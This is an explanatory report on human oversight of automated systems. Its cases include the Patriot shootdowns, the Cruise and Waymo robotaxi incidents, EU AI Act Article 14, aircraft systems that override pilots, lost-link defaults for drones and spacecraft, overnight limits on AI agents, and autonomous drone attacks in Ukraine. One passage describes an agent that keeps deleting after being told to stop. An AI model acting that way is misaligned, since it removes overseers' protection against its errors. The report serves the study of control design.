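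Takeover times can make human supervisors seem more capable than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash, and that a driver may take over quickly but badly. Remote supervisors also have a harder job than the drivers in most of these studies, who sat in the car, had only that car to think about and received a signal when it was time to act.

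Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process can fail. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down. For faster failures, the operator can gain time with responses practised until they need no thought. A failure within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

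Automatic responses can fail too. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a separate layer of software that checks a robot's actions and can interrupt them. It blocked about 96% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the layer reduced how often robots carried on unsafely from 100% to 22%.

Supervisors also need to see when automation is working harder than usual to keep performance normal. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices until the fault is beyond control. Cowen, Williams and Cherry (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an unmanned boat that increases engine power to hold its position when there is a strong current or seaweed round its propeller. Its position looks normal while its reserve of power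 shrinks. The writers, who work for a defence contractor, want the boat to report the extra effort at once. The supervisor could then detect the problem before the countdown to harm had begun.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query that would have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence.

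According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. This was much longer than the 8 seconds before the trench, but they lacked the information to decide well. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one of the two sets of codes for identifying coalition aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, although they needed to cover only those Iraq might have.

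Their training had the same effect, since it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed their procedures.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant the batteries to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. With no real target to hit, the missile homed in on a US Navy F-18.

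The standby order had created an approval step, but the wording of the approval sounded like an order to get ready. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. The power to abort is little use to a crew that believes the missile is heading for the right target.

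The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The panel accepted that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but recommended more operator control in crowded skies.

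Operators would have needed better preparation to exercise more control. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had lost some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in 1992. He now regards a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice.

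After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and decided on each launch itself. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The new arrangement was never tested in the war because no more ballistic missiles came.

### When the fallback manoeuvre causes the injury

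A system that detects trouble may carry out a fallback manoeuvre without waiting for a human, and that manoeuvre can cause harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

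| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a mode that gradually stops the taxi |
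| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane after a side impact would normally be sensible, but it was disastrous with a person under the car. The taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

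The remote staff had almost no chance to prevent this. If they connected at the five-second mark, they had 3.8 seconds to make sense of slightly delayed pictures, decide what to do and stop the car. According to interview notes cited by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood, and another saw that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side."

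Koopman argues that the taxi should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff. That would have put a human in the loop for one decision. The car was already stationary, and a short wait would have done far less harm than moving. He suspects that Cruise didn't require permission partly because its stranded cars had been fiercely criticized for blocking streets, but he thinks safety justifies a brief wait after a collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month. According to its recall notice, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

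Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the taxi's communications system to ask the remote staff to keep it where it was. People beside a vehicle should be able to keep it still without relying on someone in another state to answer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or that police use to identify people. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so it would not have applied directly to Patriot and would have done little about the Cruise taxi. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight requirement, which has five paragraphs:

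1. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
2. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.
3. Paragraph 3 matches the safeguards to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build them in where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using the system, or do both.
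4. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":
   - (a) understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
   - (b) remain aware of automation bias;
   - (c) interpret its output correctly;
   - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
   - (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
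5. Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

Paragraph 4 covers all four powers. Point (d) includes veto and reversal. Point (e) includes stopping, and its word "intervene" leaves room for takeover. A stop button alone is not enough to meet the requirement to halt in a safe state, because a machine that stops in the wrong place, or moves someone along the road before stopping, does not meet it.

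The article sets no time limit. A provider could supply a stop button that takes 10.5 seconds to use against a hazard that causes harm in 8 seconds, and claim to have met point (e). The best argument against that claim rests on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how much that word requires. Point (b) is also weak, because people can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. A regulator would learn more from timed trials with planted faults than from a training certificate.

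### When a machine may refuse a human command

Point (d) lets a person override the machine's output. Aviation sometimes gives the machine priority instead, with both good and terrible results.

In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the two crews coordinated instructions, in this case for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed him, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. TCAS takes priority because it has newer information and coordinates both aircraft, but the pilots still fly the aircraft themselves.

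Other systems act on the controls directly. Some F-16 fighters have software that pulls the aircraft up at the last moment before it would hit the ground, though the pilot can override it. In 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. Airbus computers normally block commands that would stall the aircraft. When a US Airways flight lost both engines in 2009 and came down on the Hudson River, this protection let the captain pull his stick fully back without risking a stall.

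An aircraft that obeys every command can also be dangerous. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the Alps. The autopilot followed the setting, the ground-proximity system could only sound a warning, and 150 people died. Any rule about whose command takes priority depends on a guess about who will be trustworthy. Airlines had adopted the cockpit door lock to keep hijackers out, so it gave the person inside priority over the person outside.

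Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are evidence against machine authority. On each aircraft, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Pilots could disable MCAS with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the first crew had to diagnose a system they had never heard of. The second crew used the switches but could not regain control by hand in time.

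Sometimes the person is right because he knows something the machine does not. In 1983 Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A machine with authority over him would have reported one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human behaviour as a fault, although procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt.

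Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) draws a more pessimistic lesson from Petrov. It argues that he had 30 minutes, while modern systems decide in milliseconds, and that boredom and network delays make supervision harder still. This is a good reason not to rely on a supervisor where harm follows within milliseconds. But designers can often add a delay between a system's decision and its action, as Cruise could have done.

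These cases suggest that a machine should be able to refuse when it can measure a danger, such as the ground ahead, with independent sensors and the person has too little time or information to deal with it. People who work with the machine should know that it can refuse and should have practised switching it off. MCAS relied on one sensor, and its pilots had not even read about it.

Designers can let a machine refuse to start an action far more freely than they let it refuse to stop one. If an agent declines to delete a customer database until a second person confirms the order, a mistaken refusal delays the work by perhaps an hour. But an agent that keeps deleting after someone says "stop", because it calculates that the order is a mistake, has removed the main protection against its own errors. Machines such as aircraft need exceptions, because stopping may itself be dangerous.

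People may be reluctant to use an override even when the machine will obey it. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp, predicts that soldiers will hesitate to contradict a weapon that is usually right, and will hesitate more as it improves. Jensen and Sharp want states to encourage justified interventions and to hold people responsible for unjustified ones that make matters worse, unless the intervention was reasonable at the time. This is fair in principle, but a supervisor with seconds to act cannot be sure how an inquiry will judge her decision. If her employer punishes needless stops, she will wait for more evidence, and the extra seconds will count against her in the time test.

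## Setting what a system does when contact is lost

Operators cannot override a system that their commands cannot reach, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do on its own. They have to specify how the system recognises that it has lost contact, how long it waits, what it does next, which permissions it keeps and how a person regains control.

### Recognising the loss

Links often fade before they fail. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, compares this to a phone call from a train entering a tunnel, when scraps of speech still get through after conversation has become impossible. An aircraft that waited until no signal got through would therefore recognise the loss too late.

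Aviation rules avoid this by defining a lost link in terms of what the pilot can still do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, has adopted definitions that countries are now writing into national law. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), which took effect in November 2026, is one example. A link counts as interrupted if it is unavailable, intermittent, too slow or too unreliable. It counts as lost if it stays, for longer than a set period called the decision time, too poor for the pilot to "actively manage the flight in a safe and timely manner".

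Software usually detects the loss with a heartbeat, a short numbered message that each side sends every second or so. If several fail to arrive, or arrive too late, a timer starts. Heartbeats can also reveal a one-way loss. If the ground station sends back the number of the last message it received, the aircraft can tell that its reports no longer get through, even though commands still reach it. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats a failure in either direction as a lost link (*5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, 2016).

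### How long to wait

A short wait before declaring the link lost produces false alarms. Suppose a drone's link drops out 20 times per flight, for 5 seconds on average, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short dropouts are more common than long ones. With a 10-second wait, the drone would declare a lost link almost three times per flight. With a 30-second wait, it would do so about once in 20 flights, but it would fly further with nobody in control before responding to a real loss.

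How long a system should wait therefore depends on what is nearby. A 2020 ICAO working paper, which Sakakeeny and colleagues describe, proposed waiting 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere. At 240 knots, an aircraft covers 2 nautical miles in 30 seconds and 16 in four minutes. In one of its operating manuals, the drone company DroneUp used a wait of 45 seconds, during which the aircraft continued what it was doing.

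Air traffic controllers also need time to respond. Once a large uncrewed aircraft has declared a lost link, its transponder can send them the code 7400. They must then find out where the aircraft will go and move other traffic out of its way. In the simulations reported in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), controllers wanted at least four minutes between learning the aircraft's lost-link route and its first turn. When they had only two, they often failed to enter the new route before the aircraft turned. The researchers recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes and then allowing at least four more before the aircraft turns. Combined with ICAO's four-minute wait, this would keep an aircraft on its original course for up to ten minutes after its link failed, or 40 nautical miles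 at 240 knots.

Britain has adopted code 7400, but ICAO has not recognised it, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service. An aircraft that crosses a border might therefore send a signal that controllers on the other side do not expect.

### Choosing a default

After the wait, the system follows its default. Each of the usual choices suits some circumstances and fails in others.

| Default | What favours it | How it fails |
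|---|---|---|
| Continue | Others can predict it, and some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway | The task may no longer be safe or wanted |
| Hold | The link may return, and the system has committed itself to nothing | It uses up fuel or battery and may block others |
| Return | It often leads back into radio range, and the owner recovers the machine | The way back may be blocked, "home" may be a ship that has moved, and in war the route may reveal the operator |
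| Land | It ends the flight before the energy runs out | There may be water, a road or a crowd below |
| Stop | It is simple and suits machines that are stable at rest | The machine may stop in a dangerous place or in someone's way |

Most procedures combine several of these. A small drone might hold, then return, then land somewhere safe if it cannot get home. Its battery limits how long it can hold. If it has 18 minutes of power left, needs 9 to return and must keep 4 in reserve, it can hold for at most 5 minutes. The limit shrinks as the drone flies further out, so the software should recalculate it throughout the flight.

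Large aircraft usually continue their flight when they lose contact. *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, from Unmanned Airspace, describes DO-400, an American standards body's guidance on what civilian aircraft should do after losing their links. Under this guidance, an arriving aircraft flies to the last point controllers cleared it to, completes its standard arrival route if it is on one, follows the published approach and lands. Sakakeeny and colleagues explain that controllers can predict such procedures because they build on what pilots already do when their radios fail.

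An aircraft that has lost its link is harder to predict near a busy airport, because the standard arrival route often ends before the approach begins. Controllers guide each aircraft across the gap with spoken instructions. They cannot guide one that has lost its link, so they have to steer other aircraft around it. At Fort Worth Alliance, the Texas cargo airport that Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated, only one end of one runway has equipment precise enough for a landing without any view of the ground. That type of equipment is certified only for aircraft with a crew, so regulators have not yet approved the landing that ends the default procedure for routine use.

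DO-400 does not bind operators unless the FAA adopts it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would require lost-link procedures for drones that fly at low altitude beyond their operators' sight. The rule was still under review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The programmed response to a lost link can itself fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault kept it from starting its programmed return, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The FAA expects a lost-link procedure to include a route, altitudes and places to circle. Because recovery may be impossible, it also expects the procedure to include points where the aircraft can deliberately end its flight, since crashing in a chosen field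 is better than running out of fuel over a town.

### Spacecraft and safe mode

Spacecraft engineers plan for absent operators on every mission, because even a perfect link is too slow for emergencies. Fault protection software detects problems on board and responds without waiting for Earth. Its usual last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft switches off nonessential equipment, turns any solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. Safe mode conserves power, keeps the spacecraft at a safe temperature and preserves the chance of contact, so that people have time to work out what went wrong.

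Holding works well in deep space, where a spacecraft has no traffic to hold up and needs no fuel to stay up, but not when the mission depends on a single moment. On 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, NASA's New Horizons overloaded its main computer and went into safe mode. Each exchange with Earth took about nine hours, and normal science resumed on 7 July. If a similar pause had happened during the flyby, the spacecraft would have missed the observations it had travelled nine years to make. For the few days around the flyby, engineers therefore changed the default so that the spacecraft would try to correct a fault and carry on with its programme. Engineers have even less choice with a Mars landing, because the descent takes about seven minutes and the signal often takes longer than that to reach Earth.

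A spacecraft needs a default response to silence from Earth. Many carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, the software treats the silence as a receiver failure and switches to the spare. In April 1978 controllers forgot to send Voyager 2 any commands for a week, and the timer ran out. The link was still working, but the software could not distinguish the controllers' mistake from a broken receiver, so it switched to the backup, which turned out to be faulty. It later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good, and Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty backup ever since.

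The best defaults also have the system try to restore contact. In July 2023 a mistaken command turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was already programmed to realign itself several times a year, and the next realignment was due in October. Engineers got a command through in August, then waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. If it had not, the October realignment would probably have restored contact.

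### Driverless cars and the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car's equivalent of safe mode is the minimal risk condition, the stable stop that Cruise's taxi was trying to reach when it dragged a pedestrian. The engineering standard that defines the term, SAE J3016, allows the car to stop in its lane, leave traffic or drive back to its depot. Stopping in the lane is the easiest option but the most likely to obstruct others. A car may also stop without giving up its trip while it waits for remote staff to respond.

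On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. The company had introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

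Waymo (2026) described how the system failed in a filing to the California commission that regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars operated adequately for hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to staff began to far exceed the usual number, and staff took longer to answer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some of them stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and instructed its cars to park or return to their depots.

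Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes some stops unrelated to dark signals and excludes all shorter delays. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which probably confuses stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

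Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

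An approval step is supposed to fail safely, but doing nothing at a busy junction was harmful, and more so because hundreds of cars followed the same default at once. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timing supports his view, since Waymo's cars had detected dark traffic signals about five hours before the requests became unmanageable, which left enough time to add staff or withdraw cars. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer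 requests.

These changes should make long waits rarer, but a car still needs a rule for when nobody answers its request for approval. It could send the request before reaching the junction and, if no answer came within a minute, turn onto another road or park. Letting it cross without approval would clear the road faster, but the cars that request approval may be the ones facing the hardest crossings. An earthquake would be a harder test of any such rule, since it could block roads and cut off the network for longer. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

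### When prior authorisation goes stale

Prior authorisation rests on what someone knew when they gave it. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*, the chance that none has occurred after time *t* is

P(no change) = e^(−*rt*)

A change is relevant if it would have led the person to withdraw or alter the permission, as when children enter a field that a drone is about to spray.

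| Time since last contact | Changes once an hour on average | Changes once a day on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 85% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 96% |
| 3 hours | 5% | 88% |
| 12 hours | Almost 0% | 61% |

The same formula can set an expiry time. If the organisation wants to be 95% sure that nothing relevant has changed, permission should expire after about 3 minutes where changes come hourly, and after about 74 minutes where they come daily. More harmful actions call for greater certainty and therefore an earlier expiry. An expiry time matters most for weapons that attack without a link, because nobody can withdraw their permission.

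The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but real changes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all hours are quiet, with no changes, and half are busy, with two on average. The overall rate is still one an hour, but the chance of no change in a busy hour is only 14%. Loss of contact is also more likely at busy times, since jamming accompanies attacks and storms bring down phone masts. The loss may itself be evidence that something has changed, so the table is probably too optimistic for the periods when contact is lost. The rate is also a guess unless somebody has counted past changes.

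Permissions should therefore lapse at different times. Permission to start new tasks can end as soon as the system declares that contact is lost, while permission to finish the current task can last until it expires. The permissions the system needs to reach its safe state and stay there should not lapse. For example, a drone whose link fails still needs permission to fly so that it can land lawfully.

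If a system can sense the relevant changes, its permission to continue can depend on conditions as well as time. A spraying drone might continue only while its camera shows no people and the wind stays below a set speed. These checks must continue throughout the task. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues described earlier, filters that examined an action only before it started detected none of the violations that arose later, while the researchers' continuous monitor detected 61%. Because even continuous monitoring missed many violations, conditions should supplement the expiry time rather than replace it.

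### Agents that nobody is watching

An agent that works overnight should measure contact by the time since a person last responded to something that required attention, such as a question about the work. A heartbeat signal between two computers would continue while the engineer sleeps. An open browser tab is weak evidence that anyone is watching, and people soon click an "I'm still here" button without thinking.

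Limits on the agent then serve as the lost-link procedure. A time limit ends the run at a set hour, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage before then. A budget caps the total effect by limiting the number of files, messages or dollars. If an agent can move 20 files a second, a mistaken rule could misplace 864,000 of them between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. With a budget of 500 files, it would stop after 25 seconds. The budget must cover any helper agents the agent starts, since ten helpers with $100 each can spend $1,000. Software outside the agent should enforce the budget so that the agent cannot miscount or raise it.

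**Permission expiry** removes access after a set period, for example by issuing a password that works for an hour. Without it, a forgotten agent might keep its access for months. But access that expires halfway through a job can leave a database half changed. The agent should check that it has enough time left before it starts each step, and it needs a way to undo a step it cannot finish.

**Pausing for an answer** suits actions that need approval. The agent saves its work, sends the question and continues with anything that does not depend on the reply. It should treat silence as a "no", because otherwise an action could go ahead while the engineer who should review it is asleep. Pausing can also do harm, as it did in San Francisco. For example, an agent may have locked a file that other people need or taken a website offline for repairs. It should restore access before it waits.

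For the company whose agent clears unused files from storage, the overnight settings might look like this:

| Setting | From 7 pm to 7 am |
|---|---|
| Moving files to the holding folder | Up to 500 files |
| Permanent deletion | Not allowed; requests wait for the morning |
| Messages to customers | Not allowed |
| Access to storage | Expires every hour and renews only while the agent is within its limits |
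| Three failed actions in a row | The agent pauses and calls the engineer on duty |
| Question unanswered after 30 minutes | Counts as "no" |

The budget should renew only after someone has looked at the previous night's work. If it refilled automatically at midnight, the agent could damage another 500 files every night of a holiday week.

### Handing control back

A system also needs a rule for whether to resume following the operator's commands as soon as the link returns. Under the ICAO rules that Sierra Leone has adopted, an aircraft returns to normal control automatically if the interruption ended within the decision time, but the pilot must take a deliberate action first if the aircraft had already declared a lost link. By then the aircraft may have turned or descended, and controllers may have moved other traffic around its new route. An immediate return to the old plan could cause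 a conflict that the lost-link procedure had avoided.

When contact returns, the system should first report where it is, what it is about to do and, from stored data, what it has done since losing contact. The operator then chooses whether to resume the old task, change it or leave the default behaviour running. A weak link may return for a few seconds and fail again, so the system should wait until the connection has been stable for a while before returning control. Otherwise it could switch repeatedly between obeying the operator and following its default.

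Commands that queued up during the loss need care because they may be out of order or out of date when they arrive. Suppose a pilot tells a drone to descend to 200 feet, gets no response, and then tells it to climb because a crane is in the way. If both commands arrive two minutes later in the wrong order, the drone will end up at 200 feet beside the crane. Even if they arrive in the right order, it will descend before it climbs. The Sierra Leone regulation requires the link to use time stamps to put messages in order, and it gives flight-control messages priority over routine ones. Priority gets an urgent command through sooner, but the drone cannot tell from it whether the pilot still wants the command carried out.

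A safer arrangement gives every command a number, a sending time and an expiry time. Once the system declares that contact is lost, both ends set aside any commands still queued. After contact returns, the operator sees the unsent commands and decides which to send again. A "stop" command should still take effect even if it arrives late. Commands that specify a result are also safer than those that specify a change. "Go to 300 feet" means the same thing after a delay, while the result of "climb 100 feet" depends on the drone's altitude when it acts on the command, and repeating the command adds another 100 feet.

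A command's expiry time must allow for the normal delay. A command to a Mars rover may be 20 minutes old when it arrives and still be valid, because engineers wrote it for the conditions they expected the rover to be in by then. Checking whether a command has expired requires an accurate clock, and jamming can cut a drone off from the satellite signals that set its clock. Sequence numbers still show the order in which commands were sent, but not their age. If the drone cannot trust its clock, it should ask for confirmation of every command except a stop.

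Late approvals raise the same problem for agents. At one in the morning, the storage agent asks to delete 40 files, and at eight the engineer approves. By then, a colleague in another time zone has started using three of them. The approval should cover only the listed files in the state the engineer saw, so the agent should check each file again before deleting it. It should leave out any that have changed and ask about them separately. Network software also often resends a message when it receives no reply, which could cause a single approved payment to go out twice. To prevent this, each approval needs a unique number that works only once.

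## Authorising weapons that may lose contact after launch

A survey drone that loses contact can turn back or land with little harm. If an attack drone did the same, the enemy could defeat it by jamming it. Armies therefore want drones that can continue an attack alone, which means a person has to make the important decisions before the link fails.

### How jamming ends remote control

An ordinary attack drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and the other carrying steering commands to the drone. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. It can be weak if it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the commands. The noise becomes stronger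 relative to the commands as the drone approaches a target with a jammer beside it, and hills or buildings may block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

The usual remedy is terminal guidance. While the video still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The drone's computer stores that part of the image, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it, without needing a signal from the pilot. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 400 metres reaches the vehicle in about 14 seconds. If jamming cuts the link during that time, the pilot cannot stop the attack, but the target is still one that a person chose moments earlier from live video.

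### Steering to a target and choosing one

US policy distinguishes weapons that steer themselves to a target from weapons that choose one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. These can be individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as one model of tank. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it.

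| What a person chooses before contact is lost | What the drone does alone | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| One lorry, marked on the video | Steers to it | Semi-autonomous |
| A column of four tanks | Picks one of the four and steers to it | Semi-autonomous |
| Any tank of a certain model in a 2-kilometre square | Searches, selects and attacks | Autonomous |
| Anything that moves in the square | Searches, selects and attacks | Autonomous |

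Some weapons are hard to classify. The directive counts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics make it likely that its sensor will detect only the target they chose. However, another vehicle could still drive into the sensor's view during the flight.

Terminal guidance can also turn into target selection by accident. This can happen if the marked lorry passes behind trees and the drone searches for something similar. At 50 kilometres an hour, the lorry could be anywhere within 42 metres of where it disappeared after 3 seconds, and within 139 metres after 10. The longer search covers 11 times the area and is far more likely to find a different lorry. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone stop searching after a few seconds.

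Sometimes only a setting separates a semi-autonomous weapon from a fully autonomous one. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy. An inspector could learn what such a weapon can do by examining it, but not which setting its crew would use.

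### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

In Ukraine, most drones that finish an attack on their own are steering to a target that a person picked. Two reported cases involve more autonomy, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

The earlier case is a 2024 test near Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described it to New Scientist. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator Mode", a setting in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. They had no video feed or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said his company had not repeated the trial.

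New Scientist's interview is first-hand evidence only of what Kokhanovskyy said. He makes drones and may benefit from the publicity. The drones sent nothing back, so proof of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a surveillance drone or soldiers who later reached the spot. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim, but *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats it as fact, stating that at least two soldiers died and that these were probably the first such killings. Even if the account is accurate, they may not have been the first. In 2021 a UN panel described drones in Libya that could attack without a data link, though it did not confirm that they had killed anyone.

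The other case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says that Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found an Nvidia module (a small computer that can run AI models) and unencrypted object-recognition software.

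This case is stronger than the Bakhmut one because other experts could in principle check the software, although the investigators belong to one side of the war. The software can show what the drone was able to recognise, but that alone doesn't prove what the drone decided on that flight.

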